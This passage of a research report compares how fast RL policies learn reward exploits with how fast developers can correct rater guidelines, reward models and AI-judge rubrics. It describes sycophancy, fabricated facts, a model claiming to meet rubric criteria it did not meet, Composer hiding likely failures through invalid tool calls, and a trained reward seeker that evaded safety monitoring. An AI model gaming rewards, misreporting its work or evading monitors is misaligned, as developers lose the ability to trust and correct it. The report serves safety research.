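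The curve shows how much a policy can change before a flawed reward makes it worse, but not how long that takes. Two runs can reach the same KL divergence after very different numbers of steps. Like the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the experiment covers only reward-model errors.

### Exploits of people's reactions

Wong and colleagues built two further tests that are closer to approval exploits. In one, a model answers patients' medical questions, and the patient suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a real doctor's answer and half a point for agreeing with the patient's mistake, which simulates a judge who likes agreement. The policy became more sycophantic even though correct answers earned twice as many points. After training, it went along with wrong suggestions roughly 23 percentage points more often than a policy trained without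 the half-point (calculated). Unlike test tampering, the habit was present at the start and grew gradually. The policy also used phrases such as "You're absolutely right" more often, although they earned no points.

In the other test, a model writes short biographies and earns reward for detail, accuracy and quality. Doubling the weight on detail made it invent facts. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while its accuracy fell from 0.23 to 0.11. This happened much earlier than in the coding runs, so the researchers trained for 200 steps instead of 400. The model could already write a plausible date without knowing the right one, so it did not have to find anything new.

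Language models did the judging in both tests. The most detailed account of exploits by a policy trained on real people's reactions comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training the model on its users' behaviour, such as whether they keep its edits or send an annoyed reply. The company turns billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

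Composer learned at least two exploits this way. The training system used to discard any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, meaning a badly formed request to read a file or run a command. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, and so avoided a low score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other exploit, which looked more like good behaviour, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking. Jackson and colleagues say the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if nobody had intervened. They noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

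A needless question is similar to an empty caveat, since both can look careful while keeping the model from being wrong. But Cursor could correct the reward without rewriting any guidelines, as OpenAI could with GPT-4o.

An exploit could take many five-hour cycles to take over. If each cycle counts as one RL step, the 20-step rise that Prime Intellect saw would take about four days, and 100 steps would take about three weeks (calculated). The real times could be much shorter, because each of Cursor's cycles uses far more data than a step in those experiments and may include several updates. Cursor gives no dates for either exploit.

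Cursor is also reporting on its own product, and describes only exploits that it caught and fixed. It argues that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users trying to get something done reject work that would pass a benchmark. That is plausible for code that doesn't run, but less convincing for faults that users like, such as the flattery in one version of GPT-4o.

### How well small coding experiments represent approval exploits

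Khalifa and colleagues caution that their game does not represent exploits of reward models that judge ordinary language. One difference is how much reward an exploit gains. Tampering with a test can earn the full reward where an honest attempt earns almost nothing, while adding a caveat to an answer might raise its score by one point when scores vary by several points for other reasons. The smaller gain should make exploits of language-judging reward models spread more slowly, but they also tend to be more common at the start.

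A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests that an exploit's starting frequency can matter more than its advantage per response. Suppose 10% of responses have an empty caveat, the caveat adds one point, and other differences give scores a standard deviation of two points. A response with the caveat then has an average advantage of about 0.45, compared with 3.87 for the lone case of tampering in the earlier example. But a batch of 256 rollouts contains about 26 such caveats and, at a starting rate of 0.09%, an average of only 0.23 cases of tampering. The total push towards caveats is therefore about 13 times as strong at first. Tampering can still catch up later because each case has a much larger advantage.

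Emoji use in Meta's character model more than doubled in 120 steps without any direct reward. This is only partial evidence of how quickly an exploit spreads, because a directly rewarded habit might have spread faster.

Model size is harder to allow for. SimHack's predictions carried over from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which is some evidence that the dynamics don't depend much on size. But frontier models are far larger. They may find exploits that a small model never would, and their developers can sample more rollouts per step, so the search should take fewer steps. But they also solve more tasks honestly, which leaves less room for an exploit to raise their reward. In the small-model experiments, the researchers also let training continue after the exploit appeared, while a developer would probably stop if anyone noticed it.

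Each step also takes longer at the frontier, especially when a rollout involves hours of work with tools. The three-day rollback of Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough sense of scale. If the policy needed 100 steps in those three days to learn to address "the reviewer", each step could have taken at most 43 minutes (calculated). An exploit time between a few hours and three days seems reasonable for an approval exploit that starts in at least 1% of responses and that the reward clearly favours (assumed). A rare or weakly rewarded exploit could take weeks, or never reach onset.

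## Which side is faster when the steps are added up?

Under the central assumptions, correcting a rater blind spot takes about 60 days, while an approval exploit spreads to half the policy's responses in about 25 hours. Both figures are estimates, so the gap matters only if it holds under other reasonable assumptions.

### Adding up the human delays

The table below converts the earlier estimates into calendar days.

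| Delay | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 days | 30 days | 120 days | calculated from published dates |
| Rewriting | 7 days | 21 days | 56 days | assumed |
| Retraining raters | 3 days | 7 days | 14 days | assumed |
| Collecting comparisons | 3 days | 8 days | 24 days | calculated; low and high include assumed waits |
| Retraining the reward model | 1 day | 4 days | 7 days | assumed |
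| Sum | 17 days | 70 days | 221 days | calculated |
| Saved by overlap | 3 days | 10 days | 22 days | assumed |
| **Correction time** | **14 days** | **60 days** | **199 days** | calculated |

The three values for noticing come from Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-4o and the goblins. The central value for collecting comparisons is how long it would take to collect 5,000 of them at the pace of Anthropic's 2022 project. No company has reported any of the fifteen figures as the time a step took in a guideline revision.

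Lambert describes contracts in which teams hope to see results by the fourth or fifth week, which gives a rough check on two of the rows. The high values for collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model add up to about the same time, 31 days. A developer who has to sign a new contract should therefore expect these two steps to take closer to the high values than the central ones.

The overlap row depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order. It includes the full time for noticing and rewriting, but only roughly half the time for the last three steps, based on an assumed saving from overlap.

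The saving can disappear if raters fail their test. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual practice in annotation projects as retraining the raters or, preferably, refining the guidelines. The work then returns to the second row of the table, and any comparisons collected in the meantime may follow an outdated rule.

The low and high columns assume that all five steps go well or badly together. That would be unlikely if the delays were independent, but they often share a cause. A slow contractor, for example, could hold up the pilot, the raters' training and the collection of comparisons.

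### How long the exploit takes

In the small experiments on exploit speed, a behaviour that began in at least about 1% of responses usually reached half of them within 100 steps. The central estimate uses 100 steps, which probably favours the human side.

Time per step varies more. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* describes training GLM-5, a very large model, on software engineering tasks with 28 servers. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) trained smaller models to work with long documents. *SortedRL* (2026) and *TAILROLL* (2026) both propose ways to speed up training and give typical step times for comparison.

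| Model and task | Source | Minutes per step |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, software engineering | Prime Intellect | under 5 (reported) |
| 4 billion parameters, long documents | *Beyond Reward Engineering* | 13 (calculated) |
| 14 billion, competition maths, responses up to 8,000 tokens | *TAILROLL* | 16 (reported) |
| 30 billion, long documents | *Beyond Reward Engineering* | 17 (calculated) |
| 32 billion, reasoning | *SortedRL* | 15–20, for sampling the responses alone (reported) |
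| 8 billion, long documents | *Beyond Reward Engineering* | 30 (calculated) |
| 14 billion, competition maths, responses up to 16,000 tokens | *TAILROLL* | 52 (reported) |

The largest model here has the shortest steps, so model size is a poor guide to step time. Hardware and response length matter at least as much. Doubling the limit on response length more than tripled the step time of the 14-billion-parameter model.

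The next table uses 5, 15 and 45 minutes per step. It pairs the fastest correction with the slowest exploit, and the slowest correction with the fastest exploit, to give the widest range.

| | Best case for the developer | Central | Worst case for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction time | 14 days | 60 days | 199 days |
| Steps to onset (assumed) | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Time per step (assumed) | 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
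| Exploit time (calculated) | 75 hours | 25 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Correction time ÷ exploit time (calculated) | 4.5 | 58 | about 1,400 |
| RL steps on the faulty reward if training continues (calculated) | about 450 | about 5,800 | about 57,000 |

In the best case, the exploit still reaches onset about eleven days before the corrected reward enters training.

Few runs would last long enough to reach the larger step counts. The runs in *Beyond Reward Engineering* lasted 50 or 100 steps. The Allen Institute for AI reports in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the final reinforcement learning runs for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about five days. It later continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 processors. The first version took about 56 days from the start of training to its evaluation.

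The central estimate of 60 days for a correction is longer than both Olmo 3 runs combined, which took 26 days. If the model had picked up a rater blind spot on the first day of reinforcement learning, the developers could have finished both runs before the reward was corrected, and the first model to train on the corrected reward might well have been a successor. The 5,800 steps are therefore best read as the number the developer's hardware could run in 60 days, on this model and perhaps on the next one.

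### If the developer stops the run

The developer can stop the training run, so the policy's speed is partly the developer's choice. In the central case, noticing the fault takes 30 of the 60 days, so a developer who stops training as soon as someone recognises it avoids half of the 5,800 steps.

Even if someone notices the exploit in only three days, the policy will have trained for 288 steps at 15 minutes each, nearly three times as many as it needed to reach onset. To stop the run before onset, someone would have to notice the exploit within 25 hours.

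A developer can also undo the training steps, as Anthropic did when it rolled back three days of training on Mythos Preview. This requires a checkpoint without the exploit, and it works better before release than after. Rolling back doesn't change the guidelines, so resuming training too early would probably bring the exploit back. If the 224 processors used for Olmo 3 sat idle for the 30 days between recognition and a corrected reward, the developer would lose about 161,000 processor-hours (calculated), though it would more likely give the processors to another project.

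If the developer catches an exploit before release, it may do little harm, and then it hardly matters that the policy found it before the guidelines could be revised. This seems mostly true of empty caveats, because the developer loses a few days of training but no user reads them.

It is less convincing for exploits that amount to cheating. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model the size of Claude Opus that Anthropic trained on 80 of its own training environments that it knew were exploitable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. Neither the model as it was before this training nor any of the several public Anthropic models tested misbehaved to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

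The researchers found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or pursued reward beyond the task at hand. They also chose environments because they were flawed, so the model had far more opportunities to cheat than in an ordinary run. One bad rule about caveats is a much milder flaw. But the experiment suggests that a policy can learn something general from being rewarded for cheating, and correcting one reward later may not remove it.

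### Which assumptions could reverse the result

The following table changes one input at a time from the central case.

| Input changed | New value | Correction time | Exploit time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 60 days | 25 hours | 58 |
| Noticing | 3 days | 33 days | 25 hours | 32 |
| Noticing | 120 days | 150 days | 25 hours | 144 |
| Rewriting | 7 days | 46 days | 25 hours | 44 |
| Rewriting | 56 days | 95 days | 25 hours | 91 |
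| Last three human steps | low values | 55 days | 25 hours | 53 |
| Last three human steps | high values | 74 days | 25 hours | 71 |
| Time per RL step | 5 minutes | 60 days | 8.3 hours | 173 |
| Time per RL step | 2.5 hours | 60 days | 10.4 days | 5.8 |
| Growth of the exploit | three weeks | 60 days | 21 days | 2.9 |

No single change makes the human side faster than the policy. The human side is still slower when the error is in the reward model, even though correcting that error doesn't require rewriting the guidelines or training the raters. Using the central values, the remaining three steps take 42 days in sequence, about 40 times as long as the policy takes to find an exploit.

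The human inputs matter less than one might expect, because noticing the fault can take longer than the exploit takes to develop. If a developer noticed the fault in three days and everything after that took five hours, the length of one training cycle at Cursor, the corrected reward would still arrive about two days after the exploit began.

Slow steps narrow the gap much more. The value of 2.5 hours comes from *VSearcher* (2026), which trained models to search the web and allowed up to that long for each attempt at a task. This is a time limit rather than a measured step time, so a typical step was probably much shorter. Even at 2.5 hours each, 100 steps would take only 10.4 days. Slow steps alone would reverse the central result only if each took more than 14.4 hours. Against the fastest correction, which takes 14 days, the threshold is about 3.4 hours, which an agent working on long tasks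 could conceivably reach.

Developers also have good reason to make steps shorter. In its test with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, *TAILROLL* cut the average step from 52 minutes to 41, partly by ending some rollouts early. At those speeds, 100 steps take 68 hours instead of 87 (calculated). If the policy still needs the same number of steps to learn an exploit, it learns the exploit sooner, while the raters' schedule stays the same.

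The human side is most likely to be faster when an exploit grows slowly. If an exploit takes three weeks to reach onset and the developer completes the 14-day correction, the new reward is ready a week before onset. Exploits might grow this slowly if they are rare or if the reward only slightly favours them.

But the two halves of that case are hard to reconcile. The 14-day correction requires someone to notice the exploit within three days, and an exploit that grows over three weeks is likely to be rare that early. The developer would probably have to be looking for it already. If noticing takes the central estimate of 30 days and every other step takes its low value, correction takes 41 days and the exploit is faster again.

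The goblins are the closest we have to a real example. Mentions of them rose over several model releases but presumably never reached half of all responses, so by the definition of onset used here, OpenAI corrected the fault first. It removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered the training data for words like "goblin", but too late for GPT-5.5. A threshold of half the responses makes the developer look too fast when a fault is conspicuous at a much lower rate.

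### Delay and capacity

So far, the comparison has covered only one exploit. A developer may face several at once, and a team that can eventually fix each one may still fall behind.

Suppose new exploits arrive at a rate a, and the team can work on c of them at once, with each taking a time T. The team finishes c/T of them per unit of time, so the backlog grows when

a > c/T

Suppose a team can run three revisions at once, and each takes 30 days from recognition to a corrected reward, as in the central case. The team then finishes one every ten days on average. If someone finds a new exploit every week, the team falls behind. After six months, 26 exploits have arrived and the team has corrected about 18, leaving about eight. The next exploit will be ninth in line, so its correction will arrive after about 90 days instead of 30.

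The team could add people so that it can run more revisions at once. With four it would still fall slightly behind, but with five it would keep up. Alternatively, it could continue to run three at once and shorten each to less than 21 days. Either way, it would want some spare capacity, because exploits won't arrive at regular intervals and a cluster of them can create a backlog even when the average rate is manageable.

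Adding people in this way removes the queue but doesn't make any single correction faster. A team that can handle five revisions at once still takes 30 days to finish each one, while the policy needs only 25 hours to find an exploit.

Meta's data collection for Llama 2 shows that capacity can grow without shortening the delay between batches. According to *Llama 2*, later batches were generally larger because Meta took on more raters and the existing ones became faster with practice, but the batches still arrived weekly. The comparisons also became harder because the model improved and raters more often found the two responses about equally good. A team can therefore process more comparisons without learning proportionally more about what raters prefer.

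Revisions can also interfere with each other. If one team edits the rules on caveats while another edits the rules on medical advice, their instructions may conflict, so c is not simply the number of people divided by the number each revision needs. But one round of rater training can cover several new rules, which raises c with little extra work.

One good rule may also block many exploits. Requiring caveats to give the reader something to act on could prevent padding with disclaimers, vague warnings and needless referrals to experts. In the example, if corrections prevented enough later exploits to halve the arrival rate, a new one would arrive every two weeks and the team could clear its backlog.

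A revision can also create a new exploit. If one in three does, the team in the example still completes three corrections a month but reduces the backlog by only two, before counting other arrivals. Prime Intellect found a related problem in its tests with the word "silver". Models reached sustained use of the word in half their responses sooner when the prompt told them not to write about metals or metallic colours. A 1-billion-parameter model reached that level at step 41 with the instruction and step 64 without it, and a 3-billion-parameter model reached it at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it.

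Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made the word more likely to occur to the model. These instructions went to the policy, and raters reading a rule might react differently. Broad rules probably reduce the number of exploits on balance, but a developer would have to count new exploits before and after a revision to know by how much.

### Anthropic's backlog in spring 2026

Anthropic has described a backlog of this kind in its training environments. By spring 2026, it was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to decide each case that the monitors flagged. Exploits and configuration errors began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them, which means that a had overtaken c/T.

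In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, which stopped new environments from adding to the problem. During the freeze, it asked the people responsible for existing environments to test and fix them, so staff could work on more faults at once. Each repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could enter another training run.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix. The problems included exploits, broken tasks and configuration errors, so the figure is not a count of exploits. It also covers faults that had accumulated by then, so it is of little use for estimating how fast they appeared.

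Anthropic hasn't published the number of environments or the time each repair took, so outsiders can't check the inequality directly. To use invented numbers, if it flagged 100 of 1,000 environments and each repair took three days, staff would have had to repair ten at a time to finish in a month. That sounds manageable, which suggests that a month's pause can clear a sizeable backlog if new faults stop arriving.

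Anthropic had another reason for the freeze besides the backlog. It had discovered that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because the model might learn to hide what it is thinking. It traced this to configuration errors and found other problems caused by untidy code. Anthropic might have needed to rebuild the system even if its reviewers had been keeping up.

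The account concerns training environments, not rater guidelines. Fixing an environment may only require changing a task or its scoring code, without retraining raters or collecting comparisons, so each fix is probably much faster than a guideline revision. But a developer may have many environments and keep adding more, while it might have only one set of guidelines for each kind of task. Guideline faults could therefore appear slowly enough that no backlog forms, even if each correction takes two months. No company has published how many guideline faults it finds in a month.

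## Can an AI judge that reads the new guidelines replace the slow human steps?

Raters may need days of training before they apply a new rule consistently. A language model can apply the rule as soon as the developer adds it to the prompt, though it may apply it badly. An AI judge could take over some of the work between noticing an exploit and correcting the reward. The time saved depends on which steps it takes over and whether the policy learns to fool the judge too.

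### Testing the wording on a model

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a quick way to revise an online platform's rules about which posts to remove. Experts write a rule, then choose and label a few example posts. GPT-4 reads the rule and labels the same posts without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning and clarify any ambiguous wording in the rule. They repeat this until they are satisfied. GPT-4 can then label posts at scale, or the platform can use GPT-4's labels to train a much smaller model.

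A disagreement between GPT-4 and the experts can mean that GPT-4 misread a clear rule or that the experts are relying on something they never wrote down, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which. Experts have trouble finding these unwritten assumptions by themselves because they already know what they meant.

This is the procedure behind OpenAI's claim that it cut revision time from months to hours. The post gives no dates for any revision made with the old or the new procedure, and OpenAI sells access to the model it recommends. The claim is also about moderation, where the work ends when content is labeled, while correcting a reward takes further steps.

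For rater guidelines, the procedure could replace most of the piloting done by human raters. In the slow case described earlier, rewriting takes eight weeks, including two for piloting and three for approvals. If a model did the piloting in a day, about six weeks would remain, because the other steps, such as legal review, would take as long as before. If people are going to apply the rule, the developer also needs to test it with a few raters, because wording that is clear to GPT-4 may still confuse them.

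### Which delays an AI judge removes

Besides testing a draft, a model can relabel comparisons for the reward model, or score the policy's responses itself.

| Use | What the model does | Delays it shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | labels the reference set from the draft guidelines | rewriting |
| Relabelling | chooses between responses under the new guidelines, and a reward model learns from its choices | retraining raters, collecting comparisons |
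| Direct scoring | scores each rollout during reinforcement learning | retraining raters, collecting comparisons, retraining the reward model |

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) is an early example of relabelling. A language model compared pairs of responses using written principles, and its choices helped train the reward model. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) are closer to direct scoring. A language model checked responses against short statements, such as one about whether a refusal sounded judgemental, and the results counted towards the reward.

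OpenAI contrasts its moderation procedure with Constitutional AI, which it says relies mainly on the model's own judgment of what is safe. If OpenAI is right, rewording a broad principle may change that model's choices less than rewording a detailed rule would.

Relabelling is also a quick way to deal with old votes for empty caveats. In the earlier example, 50 raters needed 2.8 days to rejudge 10,000 old pairs. A model could probably rejudge them in hours, and the developer could leave the other comparisons unchanged.

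*Rubric Dropout* (2026), by researchers at Scale AI and several universities, calls direct scoring a standard way to train models on tasks without checkable answers. The judge usually works from a rubric, a list of criteria often specific to one prompt. Some developers also train the judge. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), the AdvancedIF method uses a judge trained on human labels, which makes the judge's blind spots harder to exploit. But if a new rule contradicts those labels, the developer may need raters again.

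The next table adds these uses to the central case, in which correction takes 60 days. It assumes that piloting takes 7 of the 21 days of rewriting and that a model cuts this to one day. It also assumes one day to relabel the comparisons or, for direct scoring, one day to check the judge. Without AI, the later steps take nine days after allowing for overlap.

| Use of AI | Noticing | Rewriting | Later steps | Correction time (calculated) |
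|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 21 days | 9 days | 60 days |
| Drafting | 30 days | 15 days | 9 days | 54 days |
| Drafting and relabelling | 30 days | 15 days | 5 days | 50 days |
| Drafting and direct scoring | 30 days | 15 days | 1 day | 46 days |

Direct scoring removes nearly all the work after the rewrite, but correction still takes about 44 times as long as the 25 hours the policy takes to find the exploit. Even if rewriting took only eight hours, as OpenAI's claim might suggest, the total would be about 31 days, most of which would pass before anyone noticed a problem.

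### Revising the rubric while the policy trains

Some researchers therefore have a model look for exploits during training and revise the rubric when it finds one. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing the policy's responses with an anchor, a good response to the same prompt. Before training, GPT-4.1 is given the rubric and writes the anchors, and two other models check them. The policy's reward is the share of rubric criteria its response meets.

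At each RL step, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 96 prompts. For each prompt, CARE takes the response with the highest score, since this is where an exploit is most likely to be. A judge then does the following:

1. It looks at each criterion that the response meets, and decides whether the response meets it in substance, as the anchor does, or through a loophole.
2. If it finds a loophole, it rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition. Any response that breaks a prohibition gets no reward at all.
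3. If it finds no loophole, it picks out the largest difference in quality between the response and the anchor, in either direction, and turns this into a sharper or additional criterion.

In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the response be a script. The policy wrote Python code. CARE compared the code with the anchor and added a criterion that the script must be for a broadcast.

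With fixed rubrics, a 7-billion-parameter policy improved against the anchors until about step 100 and then got worse. With CARE, it was still improving at step 300, when it won 47% of comparisons. In three repeat runs, the win rate rose each time from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300. A simpler remedy, writing two general rules against exploits before training, delayed the decline until about step 220.

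A language model judged these comparisons, so they show that another model preferred CARE's responses. They don't show how many exploits CARE prevented.

The anchors seem to matter a great deal. When people audited the judge's decisions about loopholes, they agreed with 99.1% of those made with anchors and 67.1% of those made without. Li and colleagues also trained a version that only repaired loopholes. With anchors, it scored 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of following instructions, compared with 81.2 for fixed rubrics. Without anchors, it scored 77.4, so quick but inaccurate revision was worse than leaving the rubric alone.

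CARE increased the time per step from 318 to 449 seconds. Over 300 steps, that is about 37 hours instead of 27 (calculated).

CARE revises rubrics at every step, but a revision usually doesn't affect the reward immediately. Li and colleagues explain that it takes effect when the same prompt next comes up, although the pseudocode could be read as applying it at once. With 9,000 prompts in the dataset, that is about 94 steps later, or nearly 12 hours (calculated). The central estimate for the onset of an exploit is 100 steps, which is only slightly longer.

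The wait can be longer for some prompts. Suppose a prompt comes up at step 20 and an exploit first appears at step 50. CARE can't find the exploit on that prompt until about step 114, and the revised rubric first affects the reward at about step 208.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, avoid this wait by using one rubric for all prompts, though they also test separate ones. One model reads the rollouts and reports signs of exploits and faults in the rubric. Another model summarises the reports, looks up notes from earlier steps and edits the rubric. The notes include past revisions, which helps the model avoid repeating one that failed.

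An update takes about 11 minutes, most of it spent reading rollouts. A run takes 92% longer than with a fixed rubric if training waits for each update, but only 5% longer if the updates happen in the background, because an ordinary training step also takes about 11 minutes (calculated). The models still process about 2.7 million tokens per update, or more than a billion over a run of 400 steps (calculated).

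| | CARE | AMARIS with one shared rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a revision | the highest-scoring response and an anchor | the current rollouts and notes from earlier steps |
| What a revision changes | the rubric for one prompt | the rubric for every prompt |
| When it takes effect | about 94 steps later | about one step later |
| Extra training time | 41% | 5% in the background, 92% if training waits |

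*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes a related method, DR Tulu, which keeps adding negative rules as it detects new exploits.

Frequent rubric updates may matter less than expected. Wu and colleagues tried update intervals from one to eight steps, and scores differed by at most 0.7 points on six of their seven benchmarks. They also trained a policy with the final rubric from another run, which they kept unchanged. That policy scored 40.9% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 38.9% for one trained with the initial rubric and 41.2% for one trained with a continually revised rubric. Most of the benefit came from having a better rubric, which a developer can reuse. But these benchmarks measure general ability, and an exploit might still spread further during an eight-step delay.

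Both methods can put a corrected reward into training within hours, sometimes within minutes, once a model has detected the exploit. Detection is less certain when the exploit relies on a rater blind spot. CARE's anchors come from a model that has access to the rubric, so if the rubric rewards caveats, the anchors probably contain them too, and a policy's empty caveats would look normal. CARE seems better suited to loopholes in a rubric's wording than to a rubric that rewards the wrong thing.

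### Policies exploit AI judges too

An AI judge has its own biases, and a policy can learn them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases to see how quickly this happens. One judge scored responses against a rubric, and a second added a bonus for particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a certain format. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions.

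The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The definition of onset behind these figures differs from the one in this report and requires both a gap between the two rewards and a high share of the feature among high-scoring responses. The policy found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. Caveats often do, so a judge that rewards them would probably be easy to exploit.

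The researchers planted the biases, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such biases are in ordinary judges. It does show that a second AI judge may miss an exploit. The policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7% on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3% for the policy trained without the bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5, so a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have preferred it.

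*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that stronger judges greatly reduced exploitation on medical and science tasks but did not eliminate it. Even with stronger judges, responses became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, partly because the rubrics made it easier to gain points by adding content than by avoiding errors. A judge that applied such a rubric perfectly would still reward padding, much as raters do when their guidelines overlook it.

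Some defences work without anyone first noticing a particular exploit. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the policy can't rely on satisfying the same criteria every time. Leaving out 30–50% worked best, and the method raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before reinforcement learning starts.

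AI can also help detect exploits. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for a change in the policy's behaviour. It found the exploit in all six runs and identified when it began to within 20 steps on average (calculated). Monitors that judged each step separately missed the exploit in three of the six runs.

But the agent compares early responses with late ones, so it had the advantage of seeing how each exploit developed. Using such an agent could cut the time an exploit goes unnoticed from a month to hours or days, but it probably wouldn't warn a developer before the exploit starts.

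### Claiming to meet the rubric

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe an exploit that most human readers would find absurd. They trained a policy to answer science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Before reinforcement learning, the policy had learned to imitate answers by a larger model, which had seen the rubrics and been told to maximise its score. During reinforcement learning, the policy increasingly claimed to have met requirements that it had not met.

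One task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. One policy's response included claims that it contained the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks. Another policy wrote out actual formulas and got 0.648 out of 1.

By step 600, a search for typical phrases flagged 75.2% of the first policy's responses. The researchers had the same judge grade these again, this time telling it to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all the fall came from the new grading, and checking the quotations lowered the score by only another 0.018.

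The second policy had instead prepared by learning to match a larger model's predictions for each next token in its own responses. The search flagged only 1.7% of its responses, and regrading barely changed its score.

The judge could evidently tell a claim from a derivation once its instructions mentioned the difference. A new prompt was enough to correct the scores, without any need to retrain raters or collect comparisons. This shows how quickly a developer can correct an AI judge after noticing the fault.

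People still had to notice the exploit and decide which phrases to search for. Responses without those phrases kept their original scores, so the same exploit worded differently could have been missed. The researchers also didn't train a policy with the stricter prompt, so we don't know whether the policy would have started answering the questions or found another loophole.

A separate run suggests that new loopholes are easy to find. The larger model was no longer instructed to maximise the score, and the policy learned to write outlines of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to provide an example and discuss the effect on performance, and the judge gave it 30 out of 30. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of responses as possible outlines, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

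An exploit that works this well can also be hard to unlearn. At step 600 of the first run, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the policy could learn nothing from the rubric on those prompts. Better answers to them can't score higher until someone changes the judge.

### The caveats under an AI judge

In the invented case, the developer now wants an AI judge to apply the new rule on caveats. The experts label 100 pairs of responses but set 40 aside so that they don't tune the wording to fit every example. On the other 60, the judge agrees with them 45 times. Nine of the 15 disagreements involve borderline caveats like "depends on the egg". The experts add the earlier rule that a caveat must give the reader something to act on, and agreement rises to 54 out of 60.

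The judge agrees on 34 of the 40 pairs they set aside, or 85%. This is the fairer estimate, but with so few pairs the true figure could be anywhere from about 71% to 93%. Reading the disagreements and rewriting the rule might take an afternoon (assumed), compared with days for a pilot with raters.

To score responses one at a time, the judge needs criteria it can answer with yes or no. CARE's instructions to its judge warn against vague criteria about "unnecessary disclaimers" and recommend naming the unwanted kind. The developer might write:

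"Does every caveat in the response give the reader something to act on?"

A response with no caveats passes, so the policy could learn to drop them all, including the caveat that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The rubric for the boiling-point question therefore needs another criterion that requires this caveat. A model can draft such criteria for thousands of prompts, but somebody who knows the subject should check a sample.

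Precise but invented caveats could fool the AI judge as well as a human rater. Asking the judge to quote its evidence, as Wang, Shi and colleagues did, would not catch them, because a quotation would show only that the caveat is in the response, not that it is true. To check whether it is true, the judge would need a reliable source or a person who knows the subject.

People also have to resolve disputes that the guidelines don't settle, such as the conflict between the caveat rule and the rule on medical advice. A second AI judge can help find these cases, but it may find too many. With 1,536 responses per step, as in CARE, two judges that disagree on 5% would produce about 77 disputes. At five minutes each, reviewing each step's disputes would take more than six hours, so people can review only a sample.

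If the judges make the same mistake, it will not appear among the disputes. Two judges may favor caveats for the same reason, and raters may favor them too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared its judges with a panel of other models whose decisions had been checked against experts' decisions, and still could not rule out shared faults.

The earlier relabelling test can reveal a blind spot that the judge shares with the raters if both label the same pairs. Suppose both prefer the answer with caveats in 30 of 100 pairs where the experts are confident that the plain answer is better. Only the experts' labels would reveal those 30 mistakes. The experts also need to repeat the test on new responses during training, because the policy may have found a kind of caveat that was not in the original set.

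These checks matter more with an AI judge than with any one rater, because a judge that misapplies the rule can make the same mistake on every response it scores, starting with the next RL step. In a pool of 200 raters with equal workloads, one rater who misunderstands the rule affects about 0.5% of the comparisons.

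## What else shortens the human side, and when is it better to hold the policy back?

Correction takes 46 days in the central case even when an AI judge scores every response directly. Developers who keep human raters have more steps to shorten and a limited budget, so it helps to know which steps are worth shortening.

### Halving each delay in turn

In the central case, the last three steps add up to 19 days but take only nine because they overlap. The table shows the effect of halving one delay at a time, assuming that overlap still saves the same proportion of the time.

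| Delay halved | Change | Correction time (calculated) | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 60 days | |
| Noticing | 30 → 15 days | 45 days | 15 |
| Rewriting | 21 → 10.5 days | 49.5 days | 10.5 |
| Retraining raters | 7 → 3.5 days | 58.3 days | 1.7 |
| Collecting comparisons | 8 → 4 days | 58.1 days | 1.9 |
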